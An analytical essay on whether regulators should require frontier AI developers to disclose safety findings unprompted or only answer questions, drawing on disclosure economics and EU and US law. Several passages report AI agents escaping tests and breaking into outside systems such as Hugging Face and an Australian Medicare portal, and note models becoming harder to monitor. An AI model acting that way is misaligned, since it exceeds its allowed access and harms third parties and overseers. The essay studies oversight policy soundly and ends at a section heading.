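# Affirmative and answer-only disclosure by frontier AI developers to regulators

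## Two ways a regulator learns about an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators in Europe and several American states have begun to regulate them because their models could endanger the public, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The companies hold most of the evidence about these dangers. A regulator can obtain it by asking, or the law can require developers to disclose it without being asked.

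An *affirmative disclosure duty* legally requires a developer to tell the regulator certain things without being asked. Under *answer-only disclosure*, the developer only has to answer the regulator's questions truthfully. Both rules prohibit lying, but answer-only disclosure depends on the regulator, rather than the developer, knowing that there is something to discuss.

Suppose a developer's safety staff test an unreleased model and find that it can break into a water utility's control systems with little human help. Nobody outside the company knows about the test. If the law lists such a finding as a trigger (an event or finding that starts a duty to report), the developer must notify the regulator within a set time, even if the regulator suspected nothing. Under an answer-only rule, the developer may lawfully say nothing unless the regulator sends an information request, which is a formal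 question or demand for documents that the recipient must answer. The developer must then disclose the finding if the request covers every cyber test since January, including tests of unreleased models. If the request covers only models on the market, the developer can truthfully reply that it has nothing to report.

The affirmative rule has a similar weakness. Someone has to write the list of what triggers disclosure, and if it covers only events that have already hurt someone, the developer can keep quiet about the water-utility test under this rule too. Still, a legislature can describe a class of findings in advance without knowing that any developer has made one, while a regulator that can only ask questions has to think of the right question at roughly the right time.

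The example is realistic. An explainer on US law carried by the broadcaster CNA in September 2026 concluded that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly, unless the matter also involves a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule.

### What only the developer knows

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers could report. This includes current and planned training runs, safety test results, signs that a model can deceive people or assist with weapons, and the safeguards the company relies on. It also includes the company's own procedures and cases where those procedures failed or staff never adopted them. The paper's detailed lists are more specific. Under cybersecurity, for example, a developer would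 name the known vulnerabilities in the software it uses to train models and justify using that software anyway.

Independent researchers can test a released model and may find a dangerous capability without the developer's help. They are much less likely to learn that an insider has leaked a model's weights (its numerical parameters), or that the developer will start a larger training run next month.

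Near misses, events that caused no harm but could easily have done so, are even harder for a regulator to learn about, because nobody outside the developer has suffered anything to complain of. They still matter to a supervisor. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a series of them can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, beyond the single failure that an accident reveals.

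Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why regulators have trouble seeing it. When a product is on sale, users report problems, researchers probe it, journalists write about it, and competitors scrutinise it. A model that only employees use gets none of this outside attention. It may also be the riskier version. Companies often work internally with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs, powers that no outside customer gets.

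A disclosure duty also can't always be tied to a date, because a company can gradually move from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily without anything that looks like a launch. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with new training and new tools. By March its capabilities may have changed substantially, even though no single adjustment counted as significant under the company's own criteria.

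Before a regulator can compel a company to hand over documents, it normally has to establish that the company and its model fall under the law. To do that, it needs facts it doesn't yet have, such as the computing power used in training or the model's capabilities. Kwon and Casper's example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025 under which developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Even with such a far-reaching power, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years without any official knowing to ask about it. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, solves part of this problem by requiring large developers to register, but the register doesn't list their internal systems.

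Events since that paper appeared in January 2026 slightly qualify this picture. During the year, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from tests at several companies and reached outside computers, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Outsiders can therefore sometimes learn about internal work, but only when something has gone wrong and affected someone else, and even then they may learn of it late. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and some only after independent researchers had found them.

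### Rules that mix asking and telling

Three devices soften the contrast between the two rules, and a regulator can combine them with either.

Scheduled reports are due on set dates rather than when a trigger occurs. California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the RAISE Act both require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. An official might learn of the water-utility finding this way even if it matched no listed trigger, though in the developer's own words and perhaps three months late. Kwon and Casper point out that both statutes leave the underlying test data with the company and give the state no independent way to check the summaries against it.

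A residual duty requires a developer to report whatever the regulator would reasonably want to know, beyond the listed triggers. It covers matters the list omits. For example, a developer could hardly argue that a regulator would have no interest in a model that can break into a water utility. Borderline cases are less certain, because the developer has to guess what the regulator would want, and the regulator may have to prove afterwards that the guess was unreasonable.

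A duty to correct earlier answers supplements a power to ask. Suppose the regulator asks in March whether any of the developer's models can break into industrial control systems, and the developer truthfully says no. In June, a test shows that one of them can. Under a bare answer-only rule, the developer owes nothing more, because its answer was true in March. Under a duty to correct, it must tell the regulator that the answer has changed. The duty covers only the original question, so the developer need not report June findings on subjects the regulator didn't ask about.

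The European Union has a similar mechanism. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU AI Act, requires them to update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially. The developer decides what counts as material, and Kwon and Casper see the same weakness in that discretion as in the American laws, namely that a long series of small changes may never trigger a report.

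### Publication, sharing between companies, and notice to victims

A developer can inform a regulator without informing the public, and a public blog post may not satisfy a duty to report to the regulator. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks, while the quarterly summaries stay confidential. Public companies must also disclose some information to investors. CNA explains that US Securities and Exchange Commission rules give a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides that the incident is material to investors. That standard concerns the share price, so an alarming result from testing a model may not meet it.

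Developers also share information with each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this continuous, multidirectional exchange from incident reporting, which is one-way disclosure to an authority after an event that meets a legal definition.

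The distinction matters for near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels because it argues that broad reporting triggers bury serious signals and make companies wary of sharing at all. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the think tank GovAI in September 2026, instead recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, with trials of a safe harbour (a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report promptly and fully). The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, which is a reason to read its position with care, though its worry about noise is fair. But an agreement among developers doesn't help a regulator that none of them chooses to inform, and the Forum's own brief describes sharing with government partners as something it still has to explore.

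Victims need notice for a different reason, which is to repair their systems. All 50 US states require companies to notify individuals of breaches that expose certain kinds of personal data, but an AI agent can enter a computer system without exposing any. A government can be a victim as well as a regulator, and the kind of disclosure depends on the role in which it is notified. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Australia needed that message as the portal's owner, regardless of what its regulators might have wanted to know about the agent.

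### From a proposal to statutes

In April 2024, when incident databases mostly recorded tangible harms from AI systems already in use, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report to governments, one another and independent experts. Only governments would receive details of training. All three groups would receive test results, incidents and safeguards, though a developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own.

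They left open whether this should be voluntary or required by law. A voluntary scheme might hold companies to their word by taking upfront payments and returning them over time if the companies take part in good faith. A legal scheme could offer safe harbours and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Two of the difficulties they listed apply to any affirmative duty. A developer that must disclose its test results may decide to test less rigorously, and an agency that receives reports may lack staff who can understand them. They also did not settle whether the duty to report should start on a set date or at a set level of capability.

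At the time, the United States had a form of affirmative duty. An executive order by President Biden required developers to tell the federal government about training, who held the model weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Statutes followed elsewhere. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. These laws cover less than the 2024 inventory did. Their incident duties apply to defined events, called a "critical safety incident" in the three states and a "serious incident" in the EU. Fischer and Presta judge that no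 breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

US officials have described disclosure duties that are not yet law. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force formed in October 2026 and named after the administration's term for AI, said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. Its chair, Jay Clayton, has said that it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and its recommendations are due in February 2027. Three federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, including channels for reporting near misses.

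The most recent step, on 3 December, did not change this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced for companies under its voluntary accord: an external auditor by the end of December and a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. Neither deadline is for a report to the government.

Congress has passed none of the bills before it. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), so it would probably not cover the water-utility test. A redraft of another, the FRONTIER Act, would expand incident reporting, but the bill's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes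 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

As of December 2026, the four main jurisdictions stand as follows. The entries on state powers to ask developers for information are based on Kwon and Casper's reading of the two statutes and exclude the general investigative powers that state officials hold over any business.

| Jurisdiction | Power to ask | Duty to tell |
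|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes: further documentation on request | Yes: serious incidents, without undue delay; a report on each of the most powerful models placed on the market |
| California | None specific to frontier AI identified | Yes: critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; quarterly summaries on internal use |
| New York | None specific to frontier AI identified | From the beginning of 2027: registration; critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks; quarterly summaries on internal use |
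| US federal government | None specific to frontier AI; the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive safety claims | No general duty; rules for public companies and particular industries may apply |

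## Deciding whether questions are enough

A legislature has little need to require disclosure from developers that would volunteer bad news anyway. Two economists argued in 1981 that when the law forbids lying, sellers will often volunteer bad news because buyers assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet. If AI developers behave the same way, a regulator could rely on questions and on what it infers from silence. But the argument holds only under certain conditions, some of which are hard to meet in frontier AI.

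### Why silence can reveal bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines what a law requiring disclosure adds to a law against fraud. In its example, a monopolist sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but whatever he says must be true, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards for free. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and might as well print the true number.

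Jiang's (2023) lecture slides, *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, break this reasoning into rounds, using the sale of a firm as the example. The same steps work for a regulator. Suppose a safety test gives a result x between 0 (alarming) and 1 (fully reassuring), with every value equally likely. Every developer has run the test and wants the regulator to rate its model as safe.

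1. The regulator starts by taking silence to mean an average result, 1/2. Any developer with a result above 1/2 does better by publishing it.
2. The silent developers now all have results between 0 and 1/2, so the regulator lowers its estimate for them to 1/4. Developers between 1/4 and 1/2 then publish.
3. The estimate falls to 1/8, and developers between 1/8 and 1/4 publish.

By the tenth round the estimate is below 0.001. In practice, nobody has to go through the rounds. A regulator that follows the logic will treat silence as a result of 0 from the start, and developers that expect this will publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

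Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using what he called a persuasion game. One of his examples was a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. The firm has several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. The game also has an outcome in which the decision-maker resolves to ignore every report, so the firm says nothing useful. Milgrom set this outcome aside as unreasonable because nobody would choose to ignore precise information, but a regulator that has already made up its mind might come close to doing so.

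Unravelling starts only if a developer loses something by staying silent. Grossman's seller loses money because buyers offer less for an unlabelled box. A regulator buys nothing, so the loss has to come from a decision that depends on its opinion of the developer, such as whether to allow a release or whom to inspect first. Without such a decision, a developer with a result of 0.9 has no particular reason to publish it.

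The regulator also has to be able to check what a developer tells it. Milgrom pointed out that his proof assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." That is a strong assumption when the company keeps the records on its own servers.

Disclosure must also cost the developer almost nothing. Jiang's slides include a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which publishing costs the firm an amount c, for example because competitors learn from it. On the scale from 0 to 1, a developer with result x gets x − c by publishing. If all developers with results below x stay silent, a silent developer gets the average of those results, x/2. The two are equal when x is 2c, so if publishing costs a developer 0.1, it will withhold everything below 0.2. Reporting to the regulator in confidence should cost less than publishing, so the developer would hide less. Grossman accepted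 that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and asked readers to view his conclusion against disclosure laws "with extreme caution".

A warranty can partly substitute for proof when a seller can't cheaply prove quality. A car maker may struggle to demonstrate good workmanship, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and a maker that refuses to give a full warranty arouses suspicion. A regulator might likewise learn something from a developer's willingness to accept liability. It would learn less about the risk of catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

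### When the regulator can't tell whether there is a result

Unravelling also requires the regulator to know that the developer has a result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings. In the model that grew out of this work, outsiders don't know whether managers have any information, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and pass for a firm with no news. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) explains that these models assume a firm without information has no credible way to show it, so an honest firm with no news can't easily distinguish itself from one hiding bad news.

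In the safety test example, suppose now that the developer has a result with probability q and never ran the test with probability 1 − q. The developer knows which is true, but the regulator knows only q. Jiang's slides derive the solution for any distribution of results between a lowest and a highest value. The algebra is short when every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

Say that the developer publishes any result above some threshold t and withholds any result below it. The regulator then hears nothing in two situations:

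- The developer has no result. This has probability 1 − q, and the regulator's best guess at the model's safety is the overall average, 1/2.
- The developer has a result below t and is hiding it. This has probability q × t, and the average hidden result is t/2.

The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is the average of 1/2 and t/2, weighted by those probabilities:

[(1 − q) × 1/2 + q × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t]

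A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it a rating of t, and keeping quiet, which earns it this estimate. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

q·t² + 2(1 − q)·t − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is t = [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] ÷ q, which simplifies to

t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

If q is 1, t is 0 and the developer discloses every result, as Grossman and Milgrom said. If q is below 1, there are always some results the developer would withhold. The formula also gives the probability that a silent developer is hiding a result rather than having none, which is 1 − √(1 − q).

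| Probability that the developer has a result (q) | It withholds results below (t) | Probability that a silent developer is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

At q = 0.5, a developer with the worst possible result can stay silent and receive a rating of 0.41, not far below the 0.5 that a model known to be untested would get. At q = 0.99, nine in ten silent developers are hiding a result, so the regulator has good reason to be suspicious. But the 1% chance that a developer hasn't tested its model is still enough to let developers withhold the worst 9% of results, which are the ones a safety regulator most needs to see.

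The regulator's problem is that it doesn't know whether a developer ran the test, which is usually easier to establish than what the test found. Suppose the law makes developers state which tests they ran. If a developer lists the test, q becomes 1, the threshold drops to zero, and silence about the result counts as the worst possible news. A developer that truthfully leaves the test off its list has no result to withhold, so its silence isn't a bad sign. Requiring only the list therefore provides part of the benefit of requiring the results. A regulator with the power to demand answers can get the same benefit by asking every developer whether it has run the test, and then asking those that have for the result.

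The list is only a partial solution because a developer can leave a test off it, and because a completed test may not produce a clear answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. If the test shows low quality, the seller says nothing and looks the same as one whose test was inconclusive. A useful list would therefore record whether each test finished and whether it gave a usable result.

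Bad news from outside can lead a developer to disclose some of what it is hiding. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model and found that after investors learn of bad news independently, managers may disclose what they know if it is less bad than investors fear. Suppose an outside researcher's findings lower the regulator's rating of a silent developer from 0.41 to 0.2. A developer with a result of 0.3 now gains by publishing it, but one with a result of 0.05 still doesn't. Independent testing therefore tends to prompt disclosure of middling results while the worst stay hidden.

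The results a developer publishes can also mislead. In a 1994 model by Shin, which Jiang also covers, a firm reports its good news and suppresses the rest. Suppose an AI model's true safety grade is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, there is a test for whether it reaches each grade, and the developer has a 50% chance of having each test's result. The developer announces that the model is "at least grade 3". A regulator that takes this at face value would give grades 3, 4, 5 and 6 a probability of 25% each. A regulator that knows developers withhold failed results would give grade 3 a probability of 53% and grade 6 only 7%, because the developer of a grade 6 model would probably have a higher pass to announce.

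A regulator short of staff is especially vulnerable to selective disclosure. Milgrom showed that if a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the seller will hand over the most favourable ones. A regulator with time to read ten test reports should therefore get the full list and choose the ten itself.

### When the regulator does not know what to ask

Dye's regulator is uncertain, but it knows that the test exists and what range of results it could give. Often a regulator won't know even that. If nobody there has considered that a language model might break into a water utility's control systems, the regulator doesn't expect to hear about it, so the developer loses nothing by staying silent. A list of tests helps only if the finding came from a test, and engineers may come across a worrying behaviour while working on something else. A regulator that asked in early 2026 for the result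 of every cyber test could have received a complete answer without learning that AI agents had left a test and entered other people's computers.

Grossman wrote in a footnote that if only a few specific facts matter, the buyer can ask about them. A disclosure law appears useful, he wrote, when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". His example is a house, which could have so many defects that a seller would find it very expensive to confirm that each feature works well, but much cheaper to mention the defects he knows about. A duty to disclose means the buyer doesn't have to think of every possible defect in advance.

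The same reasoning applies to AI models, whose possible faults are at least as numerous as those of houses and less familiar. A regulator could, and probably should, end every information request with "Is there anything else we should know?" But to answer, the developer has to work out what the regulator would care about, which is the same judgement that a residual duty requires. The open question is in effect a residual duty that applies only when the regulator sends a request.

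The strongest reason for an affirmative duty is that regulators can't ask about dangers they haven't foreseen, and better questioning can't fix that. However, this supports a residual duty more than a list of triggers, because whoever writes the list can't foresee every danger either.

### Whether a duty discourages testing

Kolt and colleagues worried that developers would test less rigorously if they had to report what they found. The worked example shows why they might. If developers must report every result and the regulator can tell who has tested, testing costs money without raising a developer's average rating, which is 1/2 whether or not it tests. Without that duty, and with q at 0.5, an untested developer stays silent and gets 0.41. A developer that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so its average rating is 0.59. The freedom to hide bad results is therefore part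 of the incentive to test.

It doesn't follow that the law should preserve that freedom. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people more incentive to gather information than is good for society, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. In the example, a developer would pay for a test that did nothing except give it a chance of looking good. Shavell also found that a right to silence may be useful for buyers, such as a mining company that surveys land before making an offer and might not bother if it had to tell the owner what it found. An AI developer is more like the seller, so on balance his analysis supports a duty to disclose.

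I would be slow to carry that conclusion straight over to frontier AI.

In a sale, a seller who finds and repairs a defect can get a higher price. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never dealt with the developer, so a developer may already test too little, and a reporting duty could make that worse. Developers also tend to have a fair idea of what a test will show. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that when owners know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome, and voluntary disclosure can do better under certain conditions. In the example, a developer that suspects its result will fall between 0 and 0.5 expects a rating of 0.25 if it runs a test that it must report, but keeps the untested model's rating of 0.5 if it doesn't run the test.

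The natural reply is to require developers to run the test as well as report the result. A developer then can't protect itself by staying ignorant, and the regulator knows that a result exists. Where no standard test covers a hazard, the law can require developers to watch for signs of it, for instance by monitoring what AI agents do inside the company. A regulator that decides whether a model may be released can more simply treat an untested model as though it had failed.

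A half-hearted test can produce a reassuring result, so a duty to test requires someone to specify how hard the developer must try. A law such as SB 53 relies on assessments that the developer chooses to make and leaves much of that decision to the company.

### Whether a duty produces too many reports

Banks have to report transactions that look like money laundering, and governments use the reports to decide whom to investigate. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what happens when the fines for failing to report are too high. Banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are less and less suspicious, so the government learns less from each report.

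A simplified calculation shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose a report costs a developer $1,000 to prepare, and the expected penalty for missing a reportable finding is $100,000. The developer saves money by reporting anything with more than a 1% chance of being reportable. If the expected penalty rises to $10 million, it will report anything with more than a 0.01% chance. The regulator then receives a few more of the findings it wants and many more that it doesn't need.

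Grossman described a similar effect in US securities law, which requires a company issuing new shares to disclose all facts that matter to a purchaser. When something goes wrong, investors can sue, claim that the company left out an important fact, and search its records for evidence. Companies respond by disclosing so much in advance, some of it irrelevant, that the disclosures no longer show which companies are sound.

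The evidence from banking is less discouraging than the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used detailed Italian data to estimate how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. The study concerns inspections rather than very large fines, so it doesn't refute Takáts, but it shows that a supervisor can press firms to report more without getting only low-quality reports.

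According to *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), the United States and Europe moved from a rule-based approach to a risk-based one because banks were over-reporting. The risk-based approach relies more on each bank's own judgement of what is suspicious. This approach suits AI less well, because a developer can use that discretion to disclose nothing.

Narrower triggers are a better answer. In the calculation, developers file surplus reports because they are unsure whether a finding is reportable. If the trigger is "any test in which a model took control of an industrial system without human help", the developer knows whether that happened, and a large fine gives it no reason to report anything else. The Frontier Model Forum's complaint that broad triggers make serious signals hard to find therefore applies most to vague duties with heavy penalties.

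A narrow trigger will miss whatever its drafters didn't foresee, so a residual duty to disclose is still useful alongside it. That duty should carry lighter penalties, or apply only when no reasonable developer could have thought the matter unimportant. Heavier penalties don't reliably produce more disclosure. In Dye's 2015 model, where a seller caught hiding information compensates the buyer, larger damages often lead the seller to disclose less.

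### A checklist

A regulator should check these conditions separately for each subject it cares about. It might be able to rely on questions about routine tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and still need a duty to report accidents during testing. If it can't describe a subject in advance, or can't safely wait until its next round of questions, it needs the developer to disclose without being asked. If other conditions aren't met, it can often fix the problem and still rely mainly on questions.

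| Asking is enough if... | If not, add... |
|---|---|
| the regulator can describe what it wants to know before anyone finds it | a residual duty |
| the matter can wait for the next round of questions | a trigger with a deadline |
| the regulator knows which developers have relevant results | a list of all tests run, including unfinished and inconclusive ones |
| developers would test and monitor without a legal requirement | a duty to test or monitor |
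| the regulator can check answers, including "we have nothing else" | inspections or independent audits |
| refusing to answer, or answering vaguely, costs the developer something | a binding power to demand answers, or a decision that depends on them |
| answering costs the developer little | confidential handling of what it hands over |
| the regulator has enough skilled staff to read full answers | more staff, or a full index from which the regulator picks what to read |

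## Drafting and using information requests

A regulator that relies on questions needs the legal power to demand answers and must write questions that a careful lawyer can't evade with a truthful answer. The European Union has the most developed power of this kind over frontier AI developers. The European Commission enforces the AI Act against them through its AI Office, which sent its first formal requests in August 2026.

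### The EU's power to ask

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can send an information request to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows it to demand the documentation the Act already requires providers to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether they comply. The Commission can also send a request when the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, needs information for its own work.

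Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong answer. Someone authorised to represent the company must reply. The company's lawyers can do this, but the company remains responsible if their reply is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a company that intentionally or negligently ignores a request risks the same fine.

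The Commission can send an Article 91 request only to the provider, not to a cloud company that holds the logs or a contractor that ran a test. The answer only has to be complete for the question asked, so a provider that fully answers a narrow question complies with Article 91 even if it knows of a more serious problem. The article also doesn't require a provider to correct an answer that later becomes untrue.

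The Commission can test the model under Article 92 if the answers aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Under a July 2026 regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand access to the source code, the model's weights and the servers that run the model, as well as every level of access that the provider's own staff have. They can also make the provider switch off logging of what they do with the model. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

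Testing a model shows what it can do, but the Commission still depends on the company's records and answers to learn how often the model escaped from a test last spring.

### The first requests and the replies

Before it had these powers, the AI Office relied on informal talks, with mixed results. The European Commission still describes such "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an official complained in March that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act already required. Some smaller providers had been forthcoming. In July, however, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information about their agents' attacks on outside computers before the news became public, according to Commission officials quoted in The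 Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. In October, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

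The AI Office titled the documents "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply is optional. Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, such as a chatbot, though it can be fined for a false reply. But these requests concerned the underlying models, and under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" the information.

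Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that by 9 November every company had replied and officials were analysing the answers. The Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

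The November questions are basic, and the incidents had been public for more than three months. According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked in August what safeguards and monitoring the companies had in place. A company can answer that accurately without revealing how often the safeguards failed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews account that the earlier requests did concern the incidents and followed voluntary disclosures the AI Office found insufficient. Virkkunen's own description is the better evidence, but even on the Euronews account, the Commission still lacked a simple count of incidents in November.

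The companies had also filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Since a company can't disclose what it doesn't know, a regulator can ask how thoroughly it looked.

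A legal dispute could weaken later requests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Because Article 91 requests can cover only information needed to assess compliance, a developer that believes an incident falls outside the Act could refuse to discuss it and let a court decide.

### American powers to ask

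In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, has the nearest equivalent power. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business and practices, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies about companion chatbots.

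The FTC could use the same power to ask developers about dangerous test results, but it has mostly used 6(b) orders for slow studies of industries. Its staff took about a year to report on the 2024 answers. The penalty for not replying is small, at a few hundred dollars a day after a 30-day warning, although the FTC can ask a court to enforce an order.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. When the agency suspects a specific violation, it usually sends a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents and testimony.

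Congressional committees can subpoena almost anyone, including former employees and contractors whom Article 91 doesn't cover, if the inquiry serves a legislative purpose. Enforcement is slow because Congress has to either persuade the Justice Department to prosecute for contempt or file its own lawsuit. Uuk notes that Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterms, so new committee chairs will decide from January 2027 what to demand of developers. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the new chairs would have to reissue any that are still unanswered.

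The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, the companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI has no subpoena power and can't delay a release. Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would change this.

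CAISI still learns a good deal. By mid-2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with weakened safeguards so it could look for dangerous capabilities. A cooperative developer may well show CAISI more than a reluctant one would show the Commission under threat of a fine, but a developer with something to hide can withhold its model from CAISI.

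### Asking about systems that nobody has mentioned

All the compulsory powers share a problem that Kwon and Casper call circular. When a system is used only inside a company, an official often needs the information to get the power to ask for it.

Kwon and Casper's main example is the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy could request a developer's code, data and model weights. Officials could learn far more from these than from written answers. The bill would ban developers that don't comply from deploying a model, but it defines deployment as giving people outside the company access, so the ban would not affect a noncompliant developer that kept its model in-house. Kwon and Casper think officials would probably find out about such a case only if a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the model.

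The argument is strongest for a company that officials have never heard of. It is weaker for OpenAI or Google, because officials already know that they train frontier models. An official can ask either company to list every model it has trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, including unreleased ones, without knowing of any specific model beforehand. The official can then use the list to decide what else to ask about.

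A small affirmative duty can alert a regulator to companies it doesn't know about. New York's registration requirement will identify large developers, and the EU requires providers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A regulator that otherwise relies on questions needs to receive at least this much without asking. A list of models won't reveal an unexpected event, though, so the regulator still won't know to ask about kinds of findings that nobody there has imagined.

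### The case for questions in UK insurance law

Parliament has already had to choose between these rules for insurance, and it chose differently for consumers and businesses.

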